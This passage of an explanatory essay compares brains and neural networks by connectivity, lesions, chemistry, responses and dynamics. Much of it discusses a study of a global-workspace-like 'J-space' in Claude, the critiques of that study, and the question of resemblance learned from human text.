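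The example also shows how DSA could give a false match. If someone records system 1 only at every fourth step, it appears to stay still, because four quarter turns bring it back to where it started. It then appears to follow the same rule as system 2. A comparison between a brain and a network therefore depends on how many milliseconds of brain activity count as one network step, and nothing in the network determines this.

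Designers can also give a network a version of sleep. Networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. To reduce this loss, Tadros and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, added offline periods in which the network received noise instead of its usual input, and a local rule changed each connection according to the activity of the two units it joined. Activity patterns from the old tasks reappeared during these periods, and the network recovered tasks it had forgotten.

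Replay in this network has an effect similar to one that researchers attribute to sleep in animals, so the two can be compared by effect as well as by waveform. But the network rested because its designers made it rest. It had no cycle of its own and no growing need for rest, so it lacked several features that the lizard experiments traced to separate structures.

### The claim of a global workspace

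Gurnee and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far between a language model and a theory of the conscious brain. They tested whether Claude contains something like a global workspace, a limited store whose contents many processes can use. They studied only access to information and took no position on subjective experience.

Their main tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the vector h on the vector in the final layer, at the same position t and every later position t′:

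J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The team averaged over 1,000 texts to find what a pattern disposes the model to say in general, rather than in one sentence. Combining J with the model's output table gives a pattern for each token. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at any moment, and the team uses "J-space" to mean the part of the vector made up of those few. They tested its role by removing patterns or swapping one for another, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

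| Property of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its contents are available for report | Swap the pattern for "soccer" with "rugby" after the model has chosen a sport | The model says it was thinking of rugby |
| The system can control them | Ask the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | The pattern for "orange" becomes active, though the copied sentence does not mention fruit |
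| Reasoning uses them | Swap "spider" with "ant" when asking how many legs a web-spinning animal has | The answer changes from 8 to 6, and similar swaps worked in 70% of cases |
| Many processes can use them | Swap "France" with "China" in questions about its capital, language and continent | Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
| Routine processing doesn't need them | Swap "Spanish" with "French" while the model reads Spanish | The model names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

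The controls are better than in most ablation work. For a typical concept, the J-space accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the model's representation. Swapping that part put the new word among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the team swapped the remainder. When the team stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, the remainder's effect vanished.

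A broader test removed the ten most active word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. With the strongest ablation, the model could hardly answer questions that required two reasoning steps, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on finding answers in a passage. Its translations and summaries became worse than those of a smaller, intact model. It did better on mathematical problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the written text then took over part of the workspace's function.

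Some of these results are less independent than they appear. The team selected the patterns because they affect what the model says, so the match on report is largely built in. The team also suggests that "automatic" processing could be defined as processing that doesn't need the J-space, which would make the prediction that automatic tasks don't need the workspace true by definition. The results for reasoning and for the Spanish passage avoid this problem because they could have come out differently.

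Global workspace theory also predicts ignition, in which a weak stimulus either spreads widely through the brain or dies away. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors for two countries in varying proportions, using 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply between the two countries, and for even mixtures it tended to settle on one or the other. However, the sharp switch also appeared in the full vector, and the team cites other work that found sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. The switch could therefore be a common feature of such networks rather than a sign of a workspace.

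Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, consider the discovery a landmark but say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". They list other differences. The brain's workspace is supposed to have its own kind of neuron with long fibres, while the J-space consists of patterns in units that also carry everything else. The J-space's capacity looked too large, at about 25 active patterns, compared with three or four items in human working memory. Later tests with lists of unrelated words reduced the estimate to about six words, with only one or two in any layer.

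Some of their suggested tests resemble the delay tasks used with pigeons. In one, the last word of a sequence depends on the first, with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. In another test, the model reads a passage that implies France and has to name a different country. After ablation of the pattern for France in the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France but failed to avoid the name about five times as often. This resembles a prefrontal deficit more than a general loss of memory or language would.

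Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the company invited these comments. Dehaene and Naccache also exchanged drafts with the team, which ran some of the new experiments in response. Their criticisms are specific and useful, but they are not an independent replication. A more sceptical outside explainer, *J-Space* (2026), notes that Anthropic had already traced hidden reasoning and rhyme planning in an older Claude model. The new claim is that such processes use a common format.

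The most serious gap is that Gurnee and colleagues, as they acknowledge, did not show that the rest of the model consists of the separate specialist modules a workspace is supposed to connect. They also acknowledge that the model shares contents in a single forward pass instead of through recurrent loops. Claude therefore has a global workspace if that is described coarsely, as a small set of contents that report and flexible reasoning both use, but not if the description also requires recurrent loops connecting specialised modules.

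### Resemblance learned from human text

A language model can resemble people because it learned from their writing, which is neither common descent nor convergence. Comparisons between species, such as crows and monkeys, never had to allow for this because one species doesn't learn from records of another's thoughts.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may be a case of convergence, because a workspace may be a general solution for any system that has to reuse intermediate results and report on them. Nobody designed Claude to have one, and it was present once the model had learned to predict text, before the further training that turned it into an assistant. The assistant training therefore can't be its source, but the text could be. People with limited working memories wrote that text, and a mechanism that follows their thinking may make it easier to predict.

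Some evidence suggests that networks learn about the people who produced their data. Dehaene and Naccache describe a network trained only on written records of chess games, which developed an internal picture of the board and an estimate of the opponent's skill. A model trained on ordinary writing could likewise represent a writer's attention or mood without necessarily being in that mental state itself.

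When Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space while Claude described its own stream of consciousness, it remained fluent but used much less language about feelings. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, as one would expect of a system that learned from human descriptions. This finding gives little reason to think Claude's reports reveal what it undergoes itself.

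Some human-like results may have simpler causes. Telling the model to ignore a concept made the concept more active than giving no instruction did, much as trying not to think of a white bear brings one to mind. But merely mentioning a concept activated it almost as much as telling the model to focus on it, so the model may just have been responding to the word.

Training on human text also weakens evidence from behaviour. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* (Pennartz, Farisco and Evers, 2019) recommends studying machines over time and across many behaviours, such as improvisation and spontaneous problem-solving, instead of relying on a brief conversation. A single trick would then be less convincing. But a model trained on human writing has seen examples of many of these behaviours, so finding several of them together is weaker evidence than it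 would be in a crow.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training the same kind of network on sequences that no person wrote but that require flexible reuse of intermediate results. If a workspace appeared, the task's demands would be the likely cause. Researchers could also train a network on ordinary text with discussions of thinking and feeling removed, and see which resemblances disappeared. The heading networks already come close to the first test, since they learned from turning speeds and not from anything people had said about navigation.

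Gurnee and colleagues suggest another check. Claude's workspace seems to consist mainly of words, perhaps because words are almost all it reads and writes. They predict that a language model that also produces images might develop a partly visual workspace. If so, a workspace's format would depend on the system's inputs and outputs, and the resemblance between Claude's workspace and human verbal thought would be weaker evidence about how human brains work.

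### The criteria side by side

| Criterion | What researchers can measure | What stands in for the biological feature | How a false match arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Every weight, and how strongly later parts amplify a pattern | Layers, attention heads and patterns in a shared vector | Every layer connects to all later ones, and patterns selected for their influence look like a hub |
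| Lesion effects | The exact effect of removing any set of units | Ablation, with random or equally active units as controls | Removing units with extreme activity disrupts everything |
| Chemistry | No molecules, only the effects of a signal on other units | A gain setting or a reward-error signal | Almost any multiplied feedback imitates dopamine's effect on memory |
| Response properties | Every unit's response to any input | Preferences for headings, sentences or other stimuli | The task requires the response, designers adjust the network until it appears, or the model learns it from human text |
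| Dynamics | Changes across layers, tokens or recurrent steps | Steps instead of time, and offline replay instead of sleep | The choice of step makes different rules look alike, or sharp switching is common to many networks |
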